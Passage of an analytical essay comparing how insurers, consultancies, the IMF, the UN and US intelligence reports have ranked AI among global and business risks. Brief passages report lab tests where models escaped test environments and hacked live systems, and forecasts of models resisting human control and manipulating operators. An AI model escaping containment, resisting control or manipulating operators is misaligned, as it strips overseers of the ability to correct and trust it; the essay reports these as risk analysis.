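The worst outcome described in the IMF's summary of its October 2026 stability report is a severe financial crisis, and Georgieva's "tsunami" refers to lost and altered jobs. A separate publication, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario-planning exercise on AI run by IMF staff. It also focuses on economic and financial effects.

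The missing warning is more significant for the UN than for the IMF, because IMF forecasters write about the economy and look only a year or two ahead. The UN asked about the period to 2050 and defined a global risk as something that would harm a large portion of humanity. But its AI entry was as broad as the Forum's, so the scores can't show how many respondents feared extinction.

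## Insurers: Allianz, AXA and Swiss Re

Allianz ranked AI second among the risks facing companies in January 2026, but six months later said it could confirm only a limited number of losses from AI. An insurer's outlook might be expected to be more sober than most, because an insurer that underrates a danger charges too little for cover to meet the claims. Respondents to the UN's survey, by contrast, lost nothing if they rated AI too high or too low.

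### Why insurers publish outlooks

Insurers normally set premiums using past claims, but they have no such record for a new technology. They call such dangers emerging risks. Swiss Re, a Zurich company that insures other insurers, defines these as new or changing risks that are hard to quantify and that businesses do not yet take sufficiently into account, according to Insurance Journal (2015). An annual outlook gives underwriters a starting point for deciding what to cover and at what price.

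Noticing changes in risk early also helps insurers limit how much they could lose at once. For example, an insurer that sees that thousands of its clients depend on the same supplier can cap the cover it sells before anything goes wrong. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Swiss Re considered it critical for insurers to discuss such changes with one another.

Insurers also use their outlooks as advertising. Allianz's press release on its 2026 ranking ends by recommending the company's "outstanding risk consulting" and claims handling. AXA, a French insurer, used its 2025 survey similarly, reporting in *In the face of global fragmentation, insurers are pillars of resilience* that 89% of experts and 72% of the public expected insurers to play a decisive role.

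Insurers that publicise risks have a conflict of interest, since people who worry about a danger are more likely to buy cover against it. The conflict affects the voting as well as the publicity, because respondents to the Allianz survey include its own staff and brokers, who earn money when companies buy policies. The insurer Zurich and the broker Marsh, formerly partners in the World Economic Forum's report, had a similar interest. But thousands of people vote in the Allianz survey, and most of them have no say in how the company presents the result, so the conflict probably distorts the publicity more than the ranks.

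### "New technologies" becomes "Artificial intelligence"

Allianz's annual survey, the Risk Barometer, had no separate entry for AI until 2026. Allianz (2015) named technological innovation and climate change as long-term challenges for companies. Allianz (2017) listed AI as one example under "New technologies", between nanotechnology and 3D printing.

| Edition | Entry that contained AI | Rank | Share of responses |
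|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New technologies | 11th | 10% |
| 2017 | New technologies | 10th | 12% |
| 2018 | New technologies | 7th | 15% |
| 2019 | New technologies | 7th | 19% |
| 2020 | New technologies | 9th | – |
| 2021 | New technologies | 11th | – |
| 2022 | New technologies | 12th | – |
| 2023 | New technologies | 14th | – |
| 2024 | New technologies | 12th | 9% |
| 2025 | New technologies | 10th | 10% |
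| 2026 | Artificial intelligence | 2nd | 32% |

The ranks for 2020 to 2023 come from a list in the *Allianz Risk Barometer 2025* (2025) by Allianz Commercial, the division that insures companies. The list gives no percentages. The percentages for 2024 and 2025 come from a table on the South African site FAnews.

The older entry did best in Allianz (2018) and Allianz (2019), then fell for four years. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did little to reverse the decline, and in January 2024 the entry's share was still less than half its 2019 level. Respondents can name only three risks for an industry, so many probably chose the pandemic, inflation or the war in Ukraine instead of technology.

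Allianz renamed the entry for 2026, the year it jumped to second place, and disclosed the change in the full report's methodology section. But the separate AI page of Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026) gives a "ranking history" for "Artificial intelligence" back to 2021 without mentioning the earlier name. Anyone who reads only that page will think Allianz has ranked AI by itself since 2021.

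The survey can't separate the effect of the new name on the jump from that of increased worry about AI. The 2025 entry already gave AI as its first example, ahead of connected and autonomous machines, so anyone worried about AI could have picked it. If respondents paid attention only to what an entry covered, narrowing it to AI should have reduced its share, but the share more than tripled. Some respondents must have become more worried, and others had perhaps never thought of their worry about AI as a worry about "new technologies".

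There is better evidence that concern spread from one industry to the rest. In 2017 Allianz listed the top five risks for each of ten industries, and new technologies appeared in only one list, the one for telecommunications and technology. By 2026, AI was among the top five in almost all of 23 sectors.

The national results are less reliable. AI came first in Australia, Austria, Brazil, Colombia, Greece, Hungary and Mexico, but Allianz Commercial publishes a ranking for any country with at least 15 respondents. In Austria in 2017, new technologies tied for second place in a survey of 20 people. The World Economic Forum's survey of executives put AI first in Germany for 2026, while Allianz's German respondents chose cyber incidents, business interruption and changes in the law as their top three risks. The two surveys asked different questions, but the disagreement is another reason to doubt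 that German companies feared AI most.

### What companies fear from AI

The 2026 entry gives three examples of AI risk: "implementation challenges, liability exposures, misinformation / disinformation". Allianz also sorted respondents' concerns into operational, legal and reputational risks. The operational risks include automated workflows that pass an error from one step to the next, and "failed or misaligned systems". AI researchers usually use "misaligned" to describe a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, but Allianz uses it in a list of reasons a business might have to stop work.

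Many of the legal worries concern who is liable when AI causes harm. A bank's model might reject loan applicants in a biased way, or a company might act on incorrect AI advice, and courts have not settled how to divide the blame between the user and the developer. This concern predates ChatGPT. When Allianz (2020) asked 1,718 respondents which new technology carried the greatest future risk, AI came first, ahead of digital platforms. Michael Bruch, who led the company's advice on liability, warned then that machines making decisions for people could create complex liability issues.

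The 2026 edition treats job losses mainly as something for employers to manage. Asked how their companies were responding to automation, 49% of respondents mentioned retraining, 45% reshaping jobs, and 40% replacing low-skilled roles with high-skilled ones. These respondents would be the ones deciding whom to retrain. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's report of the same month described mass unemployment among office workers.

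Allianz also reported that 44% of respondents thought AI was bringing their industry more benefits than risks, and that 19% thought the opposite. It attributed these figures to its respondents in general, but only 1,084 of the 3,338 people surveyed answered the question. That is 32%, the same share that picked AI as a top risk. A follow-up question about cyber incidents had 1,395 answers, or 42%, which also matches the share that picked that risk. Allianz therefore seems to have asked each question only of people who had chosen the risk it concerned. If so, even among people who named AI as a top risk to their business, more than twice as many thought its benefits to their industry outweighed its risks as thought the opposite.

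This helps explain AI's second-place ranking. A company that depends on a technology has more to lose when it fails, and a manager can welcome AI and still worry about it. Allianz's chief economist, Ludovic Subran, described AI as both an opportunity and a source of risk. Some respondents also worried that they would spend heavily on AI and get little in return.

### Few confirmed losses

In July 2026 Allianz compared this ranking with the claims it had received. The statement, Allianz's *AI Risk*, calls the claims situation "relatively calm" and says that AI would not yet be among the most significant causes of loss. In November the company added that AI would not make the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a repost of the press release. These admissions do not help Allianz sell cover, so they are more credible than most of what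 insurers publish about AI.

Allianz nevertheless described the confirmed losses as "the tip of the iceberg". It argued that AI's part in a loss is hard to prove, and that insurers file many such losses under cyber attacks, fraud or product liability. Employees may also use AI tools without telling anyone, as Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reported. To find the hidden losses, Allianz proposed four categories:

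- Direct losses, which an AI system causes by itself. A truck crash victim, for instance, claimed that a driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot.
- Related losses, in which AI is a material factor but the loss comes from wider business or legal problems. The main example is "AI washing", in which executives exaggerate what their company's AI can do and shareholders sue.
- Accelerated losses, in which AI helps criminals. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after a deepfake video call fooled an employee in Hong Kong.
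- Dependency losses, in which something else goes wrong and reliance on AI makes it worse. One large retailer used AI to forecast sales and run its warehouses. When a cyber-related outage stopped the platform, staff went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind.

Insurers do misfile some losses, so the iceberg argument is plausible. But the categories are so broad that they include cases like the retailer's outage, which AI did not cause and which an insurer would once have recorded simply as a cyber loss. If companies start to count such cases, recorded AI losses will rise even in a year with no additional accidents, much as AI rose in the World Economic Forum's ranking after the Forum gave it a separate entry. AI washing is an even stranger case to count as an AI loss, because the investors lose money when the AI does less than the company promised.

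The figures Allianz cites for a coming wave of claims have limits. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counted 179 AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, but reported incidents tend to rise when journalists pay more attention, and many never lead to a claim. Court filings are stronger evidence. American investors filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026, although the 2026 count comes from a different source and may not use the same definition. Hinton also cites an estimate by the Federal Bureau of Investigation that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025, which equals only about 5% of the $16.6 billion the bureau recorded for all cybercrime in 2024.

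Some of the gap is to be expected, because Barometer respondents rate risks for the coming year while claims record past losses. A new danger should therefore appear in the Barometer first. Claims also take time to arrive, since a lawsuit over a faulty product may last for years. If AI is still outside the top 20 causes of loss in 2029, the respondents of 2026 will look wrong. Allianz was already handling AI claims worth millions of euros, and it thought cases like the truck crash could cost the industry around $100 million.

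### AXA's experts and the public

AXA publishes its *Future Risks Report* with the polling company Ipsos and asks about a longer period, the next five to ten years. For the 2025 edition it surveyed 3,600 experts in 57 countries and 23,000 members of the public in 18 countries, according to Atlas Magazine. The experts ranked "AI and Big Data" fourth in both 2024 and 2025, behind climate change, geopolitical instability and cybersecurity. In October 2026 they ranked it first, ahead of climate change (Ipsos, *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, 2026). AI had not led the list in any of the previous twelve editions. The ranking varied by country, and experts in Morocco placed cyber risk above AI (Whitehead, *Moroccan Experts Rank Cyber Risk Ahead of AI*, 2026).

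AXA's result strengthens the case that concern about AI rose among business experts. AI shared its entry with big data from at least 2023 through 2026, so a change of name can't explain the entry's move to first place. The survey also took place months after Allianz's, and both showed a sharp rise. However, some experts could have chosen the entry because they fear that companies collect too much personal data, without being worried about AI.

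The public seems to have been slower than experts to worry about AI. In 2023, British experts ranked AI and big data fifth and the British public tenth, according to CIR Magazine's *AI and data rise on list of top risk concerns*. Across Europe, AI did not reach the public's top ten that year.

The public also had more faith in the authorities than experts did. The *AXA Future Risks Report 2025* (Ipsos, 2025) found that 33% of the public thought their government was prepared for AI-related risks. A year later, *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that only 9% of the experts who had named AI as a top risk considered the authorities well prepared. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since these experts had already picked AI as a major danger. Experts also doubted that governments were ready for climate change, with just 12% saying in 2025 that they were.

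Some of the concern about AI also appeared under other risks. Cybersecurity ranked third in AXA's 2024 ranking, and Claims Journal (2024) attributed this partly to AI's growing abilities, along with political instability and dependence on a few large suppliers.

### Swiss Re's search for early signals

Swiss Re's annual SONAR report, by contrast, aims to find risks that others have missed. Employees across the company submit early signs of trouble through an internal crowdsourcing tool, and risk managers assess them. The risk managers also draw on outside sources, including a joint project on emerging risks by the chief risk officers of large insurers. Swiss Re then sorts the topics by how much damage they could do and how soon. In 2017, for example, it placed the return of inflation among the potentially most harmful short-term risks, and the underestimated threat of infectious diseases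 among the longer-term ones.

AI appears in the series as one topic among many, and often as a legal one:

- In 2015 Swiss Re highlighted the "Internet of Things", everyday objects that connect to the internet. This was a neighbouring subject, not AI itself.
- In 2017 it listed legislation affecting AI among its longer-term risks, according to Insurance Journal (2017). The danger lay in the rules that governments might write.
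- In 2024 the main topics were natural disasters, weak supply chains and underfunded healthcare, as Carrier Management (2024) reported.
- In 2025 they included extreme heat, drug-resistant fungi, plastics and ultra-processed food, according to Swiss Re's *SONAR 2025* (2025).

Swiss Re chooses SONAR topics partly for their novelty, and AI was already well known by 2024, so the last two editions don't show that the company had lost interest in it. A list chosen this way will drop a risk just as everyone else starts to rank it. SONAR can therefore show when Swiss Re first noticed a risk, but it is a poor guide to how much the company worries about it now.

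Swiss Re moved the subject to its research publications. In January 2026, Swiss Re Institute's *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* described AI as a source of both growth and volatility, and linked the outcome to whether the investment boom pays off. The International Monetary Fund took a similar view that month. In March, the institute turned to data centres as a property insurance risk. According to a Swiss Re summary, a single AI data centre could now cost $20 billion, and hail was among the growing dangers.

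### The actuaries' survey

Actuaries calculate how likely claims are and how much money an insurer must hold to pay them. Two North American bodies, the Society of Actuaries Research Institute and the Casualty Actuarial Society, have surveyed their field about emerging risks every year since 2008. For the *19th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks*, Bean and Hall (2026) asked senior executives and other professionals about 17 risks. Respondents rated financial volatility and geoeconomic shifts as having the most impact in the near term. They put "artificial intelligence adverse outcomes" at the top for three or more years ahead, often in combination with cyber attacks or financial instability.

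The wording and the pattern are almost the same as the World Economic Forum's, with AI ranking higher the further ahead people look. AXA's experts also fit this pattern, as they ranked AI fourth over five to ten years at a time when Allianz's respondents ranked its entry no higher than tenth for the year ahead. Allianz's 2026 result breaks the pattern, probably because the company asks about harm to businesses. AI can harm a business within months, for example through a lawsuit over a chatbot, even though a world crisis caused by AI may be ten years away.

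Bean and Hall found that insurers increasingly treat climate change as a risk they already manage rather than an emerging one. AI may therefore have risen in surveys of this kind partly because fewer insurers count older risks as emerging.

### Liability and accumulated loss

Insurers mostly describe AI as a liability risk because it costs them money through liability claims. When a self-driving lorry hits a car, somebody claims against the owner, the manufacturer or the software company, and one of their insurers pays. Harm that nobody can claim for, such as weaker democracy or widespread boredom, costs insurers little.

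Their larger fear is accumulation, in which one event leads to many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI error. It will pay an average of 100 claims, or $100 million, a year. If the errors are independent, almost every year will bring between 70 and 130 claims, and the insurer can set its prices with some confidence. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and once in a century it fails for all of them on the same day. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $10 billion.

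Long before ChatGPT, Allianz's *The rise of artificial intelligence* (March 2018) warned that one programming error could be repeated across many machines. It compared this risk to that of a major global cyberattack, which a Lloyd's study had estimated would cost over $50 billion. In 2026 the company had more reason to worry because much of the economy now relied on the same few models, data centres and cloud services. Bruch said in the November report that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue".

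Losses can also pile up within a single company. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that one AI event could trigger several of a client's policies, such as those covering cyber attacks, crime and directors' personal liability. An insurer that sold all of them would have to pay out on each policy for the same event.

### Exclusions and the limits of insurance

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, to exclude losses caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Exclusions are better evidence of what insurers fear than any survey, because an insurer that refuses to cover something gives up the premium.

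Most insurance policies did not specifically mention AI, according to a survey the broker Arthur J. Gallagher published in February 2026 (Business Insurance, *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*, 2026). One in five of the insurance professionals surveyed had a client with an AI-related loss in the past year, and just over half of those losses were fully covered. Insurers may therefore have been covering AI without having decided to or charged for it. Rosanes reported that some clients were asking whether their policies would pay for losses from generative AI.

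The exclusions are consistent with a fear of claims that nobody can price, and insurers could have adopted them without believing that AI could end civilisation. Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. Natural catastrophes cost them about $100 billion in 2025, the sixth year in a row at that level. That is about a hundredth of the $10 trillion in losses that Bostrom and Cirkovic counted as clearly a global catastrophe.

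Insurers have little commercial reason to discuss human extinction. Insurance spreads one client's loss across all the others, which is impossible if everyone suffers the loss together, and extinction would leave no claims to pay. The industry had certainly encountered the argument that AI could cause extinction, since Munich Re's London office hosted one of the workshops for the twelve-risks report in 2014. But in its 2018 report, Allianz expected "strong" AI, with humanlike abilities, to be "unprecedentedly disruptive to current business models". The report also covered drones used as weapons and proposed adapting income protection insurance for people who lost their work. In 2026, Allianz used the headings operational, legal and reputational, none of which would cover extinction.

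The company came closest to the subject in November 2026, with a report on AI losses. According to Hinton, the report mentions tests at AI laboratories in which models escaped from their test environments and hacked into live systems. Researchers who worry about loss of control would regard these incidents as early warnings. Hinton's insurance trade site had already covered the incidents and the debate over who was responsible.

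## Consultancies: Eurasia Group, Aon and Gartner

AI came third on Eurasia Group's list of political risks in January 2023, a year before the World Economic Forum gave it a separate entry and three years before Allianz did. By 2026 it had dropped to eighth, while it had risen in the Forum's and Allianz's surveys. Unlike an insurer, Eurasia Group has no claims record to compare with its list, but it publishes reviews of its old forecasts.

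### How Eurasia Group chooses

The list began as a note to clients. Eurasia Group (2008) credited that year's nine risks to Ian Bremmer alone. By 2011 he shared the work with David Gordon, the head of research, and by 2016 with Cliff Kupchan. Bremmer and Kupchan sign the reports, but staff also contribute, including the firm's China team and at least one writer who has worked on them for two decades.

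A forecast of what is most likely to happen within a year leaves out unlikely events, even those that would do great damage. Quartz's *Iran-Saudi Arabia, president Trump* (2016) discussed several of these "tail risks" for the year and noted that none would make the firm's list.

The one-year horizon isn't strict, though. The top risk for 2019 was "Bad seeds", the idea that leaders distracted by local crises were letting much larger dangers grow. Time (2019) explained that the most serious of these, such as a war with Iran, weren't particularly likely to happen that year. Bremmer and Kupchan can therefore rank a slow danger, even in first place, if they think the year's events are making it worse. They could have written such an entry about an AI catastrophe.

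### Who controls the technology

None of the nine risks for 2008 concerned technology. Later lists often included it, as this selection shows.

| List | Rank | Entry | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 3rd | Cyber security and geopolitics | Attacks by states, criminals and activists |
| 2016 | 6th | The rise of technologists | Technology companies, hackers and rich donors in politics |
| 2018 | 3rd | Global tech cold war | US and Chinese rivalry |
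| 2019 | 3rd | Cyber gloves off | Hacking without agreed rules |
| 2022 | 2nd | Technopolar world | Companies that governments can't control |
| 2023 | 3rd | Weapons of Mass Disruption | AI-made disinformation |
| 2024 | 4th | Ungoverned AI | Weak rules, disinformation and the spread of AI |
| 2025 | 8th | AI unbound | Weak rules, accidents and loss of control |
| 2026 | 8th | AI eats its users | Companies that exploit their customers |

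The early entries are about power. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks for 2011* (2011) appeared soon after WikiLeaks published secret American documents, and warned that governments, companies and banks were vulnerable to "sudden, radical transparency". In *The rise of technologists*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2016) worried that technologists entering politics were opaque and lacked the usual constituencies, which made their behaviour hard to predict.

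AI appears in the series by 2018 at the latest. Eurasia Group (2018) expected the United States and China to compete to master AI and supercomputing, and to compete for markets in Africa, India, Brazil and Europe. It saw danger in this competition and in a world split between two sets of technical standards. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks for 2019* (2019) added a politically driven "innovation winter" in sixth place.

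By 2022 Eurasia Group had shifted its attention from countries to companies. That year's *Technopolar World* argued that a few large firms exercised a form of sovereignty over digital space because they wrote the algorithms that determine what people see. It predicted that governments would pass laws and bring lawsuits without threatening the companies' profits. AI was a minor example in this argument. The report expected biased algorithms to make harmful decisions, and governments and companies to fail to agree on how to use AI safely.

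### Disinformation, then weak rules

The 2023 list came out about five weeks after ChatGPT's release, and GZERO Media (2023) reported that the chatbot had written the title of the AI entry. Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023) called the United States "the principal exporter of tools that undermine democracy". It blamed the business models of social media companies, which earn more when false or enraging posts keep people engaged.

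Generative AI would make this worse by letting anyone produce convincing text, pictures and video. With enough of this material in circulation, most citizens could no longer reliably tell fact from fiction. Politicians could cheaply run large numbers of human-like bots, Russia could aim them at elections in NATO countries, and China could use new tools for surveillance and propaganda. Businesses would suffer too. Someone posing as a chief executive might start a sell-off, or a rival might fake enough reviews and complaints to look like a mass movement. The entry fits the misuse framing, with some business risk, and doesn't discuss lost jobs or loss of control.

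A year later the subject was the lack of rules. Eurasia Group's *Ungoverned AI* (2024) acknowledged a busy 2023, in which the European Union agreed on its AI Act and the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. It gave four reasons why this wouldn't be enough:

- Governments would agree only on what companies didn't mind.
- Leaders would lose interest and return to wars and the economy.
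- Countries and companies would abandon voluntary promises once breaking them paid.
- The technology would improve faster than anyone could write rules for it.

The firm thought that AI could no longer be contained, and that governments should therefore try to change the incentives of the people building it. Bremmer had a personal stake in the subject as a member of the UN's advisory group on AI.

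For 2024, the firm warned mainly of disinformation and proliferation. Disinformation was a concern because it expected four billion people to vote that year. It also expected more countries and companies to acquire powerful AI, and openly available models to help "rogue actors" develop weapons. The entry mentioned accidents only in passing.

### An AI "breakout"

The 2025 entry, "AI unbound", went further, predicting that the most advanced models would show "increasing signs of resistance to human control" and that the risk of "a catastrophic accident or an uncontrollable AI 'breakout'" would grow. AI agents, which pursue a goal with little supervision, were about to become common, and companies were connecting AI to hospitals, markets and supply chains. Meanwhile, safeguards were weakening. California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive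 models, and Donald Trump had promised to repeal his predecessor's executive order on AI.

The entry uses the word "catastrophic" but does not meet the strict test for a catastrophic description, because none of its examples involves deaths on a world scale. The examples are shortages of essential goods, cascading market failures, models that manipulate their operators, and autonomous weapons. Still, the entry is the only one of the four AI entries that makes loss of control a main concern.

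The 2025 entry also ranked four places lower than the milder entry of the year before. This does not necessarily mean that Bremmer and Kupchan had become less worried, because the list ranks ten risks against each other, and Trump's return to office in January 2025 supplied or shaped several of the entries above AI. The firm's publicity was also milder than the entry itself, as Eurasia Group (2025) summarised it for journalists as a failure of governance, without mentioning an accident or a breakout.

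### The foreword and the eighth entry

In their foreword, Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) call the AI boom "the greatest opportunity and danger humanity has ever created", which, taken literally, puts it above nuclear weapons. Yet they rank AI eighth among the year's risks, between China's falling prices and a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. The entry is about advertising, chatbots and loneliness among teenagers.

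It argues that AI revenue would have to grow about tenfold to justify what investors have spent in expectation of a revolution, and that cheap Chinese models make it harder to raise prices. It predicts that some companies will therefore attract people with a free product, lock them in and then make the product worse to extract more from them, as social media companies did. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this "enshittification".

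Bremmer and Kupchan think AI could do more damage this way than social media because people confide in it. A chatbot that has learned someone's insecurities could recommend products that exploit them, and the user couldn't tell advice from advertising. They cite a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, in which 42% of high-school students said that they or their friends used AI for companionship, and 19% said the same about romantic relationships. Because the question included friends, neither figure is the share of students who did this themselves.

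Bremmer and Kupchan also blame AI for weakening concentration, and note that literacy and numeracy scores are falling across the West. This is weak evidence, because much of any such decline would have begun before teenagers had chatbots. They contrast the United States with China, whose government restricts AI products designed to maximise engagement.

The foreword and the entry can both express sincere views, because the foreword has no deadline while a ranked entry has to be a forecast for 2026. A company under pressure to sell advertisements is a much safer prediction for one year than a machine that escapes control. The foreword is also vague about the danger. In its complaint about "next to no governance, alignment, or coordination", "alignment" could mean making AI pursue its makers' goals or merely agreement between governments. Axios' *Ian Bremmer* (2026) repeated the passage without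 explaining it further. The passage is a strong statement about AI, but it doesn't mention death or permanent ruin.

The horizon can't be the whole explanation, because the previous year's entry, "AI unbound", had the same horizon and warned of a breakout. In late 2025 the firm's own reviewer judged that forecast "a bit early", which may have encouraged Bremmer and Kupchan to choose a more immediate risk. They also returned to earlier themes that "AI unbound" had departed from. Business models were central to the 2023 entry and to the advice in the 2024 one, and the power of technology companies was the second risk of 2022.

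AI also features in the 2026 report's second-ranked risk, "Overpowered", which is about China's lead in batteries, electric vehicles and the equipment that supplies them with power. Eurasia Group (2026) warns that America may build the best models and still lose the market if China can power and deploy AI on a larger scale.

### What has changed since January 2026

The eighth entry relied on several claims about AI's limits, and some were soon out of date. Bremmer and Kupchan, citing the Census Bureau, wrote that only about 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods and services. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reported bureau figures showing that a quarter of businesses used AI. The two figures may cover different uses of AI, but adoption has clearly grown.

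They also described AI as dazzling at some tasks, unreliable at others and therefore hard to use where mistakes are expensive. That is now much less true in software development. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) described how GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the system of more than 800,000 lines behind its coding assistant in about three and a half months.

Other claims have held up. The entry predicted that profits would arrive slowly, and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. The entry also said that most commercial breakthroughs in biotechnology were still to come. In September, Insilico Medicine gave an AI-discovered drug to the first patient in a late-stage trial, but the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years.

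In a separate box in the report, Bremmer and Kupchan considered what would happen if AI shares crashed. The richest tenth of Americans own 85% of shares and account for half of consumer spending, so a fall like the one in 2000 could cut household wealth by 8% and cause a recession. They declined to predict when, or whether, investors would turn against AI shares. On 5 November the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, November 2026), a sharp drop but much smaller than the dot-com collapse.

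### Aon and Gartner

Aon and Gartner survey businesses, whereas Eurasia Group writes its own list. Aon, an insurance broker, has run its Global Risk Management Survey every two years since 2007. The survey produces one ranking of current risks and another of the risks respondents predict for a few years ahead. Respondents can therefore rate AI as a small risk today and a large one later, which isn't possible in Eurasia Group's single list.

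Gartner, a research and advisory company, reports on emerging risks every quarter. Its survey can reflect a new product or scandal within months, while Aon's may take two years. That speed also makes Gartner's results more sensitive to whatever is in the news. As with Swiss Re's reports, a risk can leave the list just because it is no longer new.

Aon's pair of rankings is better for showing a lasting change in expectations about AI, and Gartner's series is better for dating a sudden one. Both surveys cover what might hurt a company and were not designed to measure the danger to humanity, so they are closer to Allianz's survey than to the World Economic Forum's.

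### Eurasia Group marks its own work

Consultancies may be presenting recent news as future risk. Eurasia Group's cyber entry followed WikiLeaks, its 2022 entry discussed the metaverse and blockchain when both were popular topics, and its AI entries moved from chatbots to regulation to agents to AI companions, roughly in step with public discussion.

The 2023 entry is the best evidence against this charge. In *Hold us accountable*, Bremmer (2024) said that it was where the firm had been "furthest ahead of the curve", because very few political leaders had been thinking about AI a year earlier. His claim is fair, at least relative to other outlooks for the same readers, but he was later than researchers. The Oxford survey was 14 years old by then, and he had contributed to the World Economic Forum's 2015 report, which included a page on AI.

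Bremmer's evidence of success is odder, because it shows that people were talking about AI, not that AI had done the damage he forecast. He pointed out that hopes and fears about AI were now "front and center" everywhere and that the UN had taken up the subject.

The firm is more candid about its errors on other subjects. GZERO Media's *A look back at "Top Risks 2022"* admitted that Bremmer and Kupchan had not expected Russia to launch a full invasion of Ukraine. Bremmer called the 2023 energy forecast that year's biggest miss because oil never reached the predicted $100 a barrel. The Independent (2016) reported that the firm had predicted, in one of its "red herrings" for 2016, that Donald Trump would not become president.

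Events could clearly prove all of those forecasts wrong. The technology entries are harder to test, and the reviews have judged them less harshly. The 2022 review gave no verdict on "Technopolar world", although it had ranked second. GZERO Media's *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024* found that AI had distorted politics in Romania, South Korea and Pakistan, but added that the technology was in its infancy and that far greater disruption was "surely still ahead". The original entry had forecast unprecedented political chaos for 2024, so the review comes close to admitting that the forecast was wrong, but presents the disruption as delayed. The entry had also predicted that OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year, but the model came out in August 2025.

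For 2025, GZERO Media called "AI unbound" the hardest risk to evaluate because so much development happens out of view. It judged the forecast premature, citing China's success in gaining access to American chips and in keeping AI from disrupting its own politics. Neither point has much to do with whether models had resisted human control. GZERO Media also did not credit the entry's most easily checked success, Trump's repeal of the executive order on his first day in office.

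The reviewers aren't independent. Bremmer reviewed his own work for 2023, GZERO Media belongs to Eurasia Group, and Willis Sparks, who reviewed 2024, disclosed that he had contributed to the reports for 20 years. Even so, few makers of risk outlooks publish a list of their mistakes. The next review can already include the 2026 report's prediction that Democrats were unlikely to win the Senate, since they won both houses of Congress in November. "AI eats its users" should be easier to judge than the earlier AI entries, because anyone can check whether the main chatbots now carry advertisements that users can't tell from advice.

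## The US intelligence community's Global Trends reports

The US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* reports looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, so they could include dangers that one-year lists such as Eurasia Group's leave out. The Council published the first edition in 1997 and the seventh in March 2021. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, closed the group that wrote the reports and rejected a draft of the eighth.

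### How the Council looked ahead

In its foreword to the seventh edition, the National Intelligence Council said that it spoke for itself and not for the intelligence community as a whole, and called the series "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments". The Council's analysts began with population, the environment, economics and technology, partly because they had enough data to project these with reasonable confidence. They then considered how people and governments might respond, and finished with scenarios for 2040.

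This method suits gradual change better than sudden disaster. Analysts can project a country's birth rate to 2040, but they have no comparable data on AI systems escaping human control. The Council mostly covered extreme events separately, in lists of possible shocks and in the scenarios, so a description of AI as a catastrophe would most likely appear there.

### 2008: robots that weren't clever enough

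The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008) begins with two tables, one listing seven developments the Council considered relatively certain and the other listing eight it considered uncertain. Their subjects include the rise of China, the price of oil, climate change, Iran's nuclear programme and bioterrorism, but neither table mentions AI.

AI appears later in the 2008 edition in a fold-out list of nine technologies that might break through by 2025. One was "service robotics", meaning robots and unmanned vehicles that work outside factories. The Council named the limits of existing AI as one of the main obstacles to such robots. If engineers solved the problem, robots could disrupt unskilled labour markets, change migration and help care for the elderly. Governments could also use them to fight with fewer soldiers.

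The Council therefore described AI mostly in economic terms, with some military interest. It worried that AI would progress too slowly to be useful, and did not mention in this passage the possibility of AI becoming too powerful to control.

Global Trends 2025 described other kinds of disaster but not an AI catastrophe. One of its scenarios is an American president's diary entry for 1 October 2020, after extreme weather has led officials to consider moving the New York Stock Exchange. Leaving out an AI catastrophe was defensible because the report looked ahead only to 2025. Four months before it was published, the median respondent in Sandberg and Bostrom's Oxford survey had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%. Someone who accepted that figure could still have expected almost none of the risk to fall by 2025.

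### 2012: empty factories

The National Intelligence Council gave automation much more prominence in *Global Trends 2030* (2012), which had a separate section on new technologies. More than 1.2 million industrial robots were already in use, and the Council thought that some factories might need no human labour by 2030. Full automation could then cost less than moving production to a poorer country. Companies in rich countries might bring manufacturing home without bringing back the jobs, and more low-skilled and semi-skilled workers would become redundant. Robots could also hold down wages in developing countries, for example in electronics.

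The Council mentioned AI itself only in passing. It hoped AI would help people find what they needed in very large data sets. As in 2008, it thought robots understood too little of their surroundings, and it called technology development the biggest constraint on their use outside industry. Its security concerns were about people misusing machines. Terrorists might deliver explosives by drone, and enthusiasts might assemble robots with "potentially dangerous capabilities" from parts anyone could buy.

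The 2012 edition also has a list of eight "Black Swans", events that would cause the greatest disruption:

- a severe pandemic
- much faster climate change
- the collapse of the euro or the European Union
- a democratic or collapsed China
- a reformed Iran
- nuclear war, or an attack with cyber weapons or weapons of mass destruction
- solar storms that knock out satellites and power grids
- a sudden American withdrawal from world affairs

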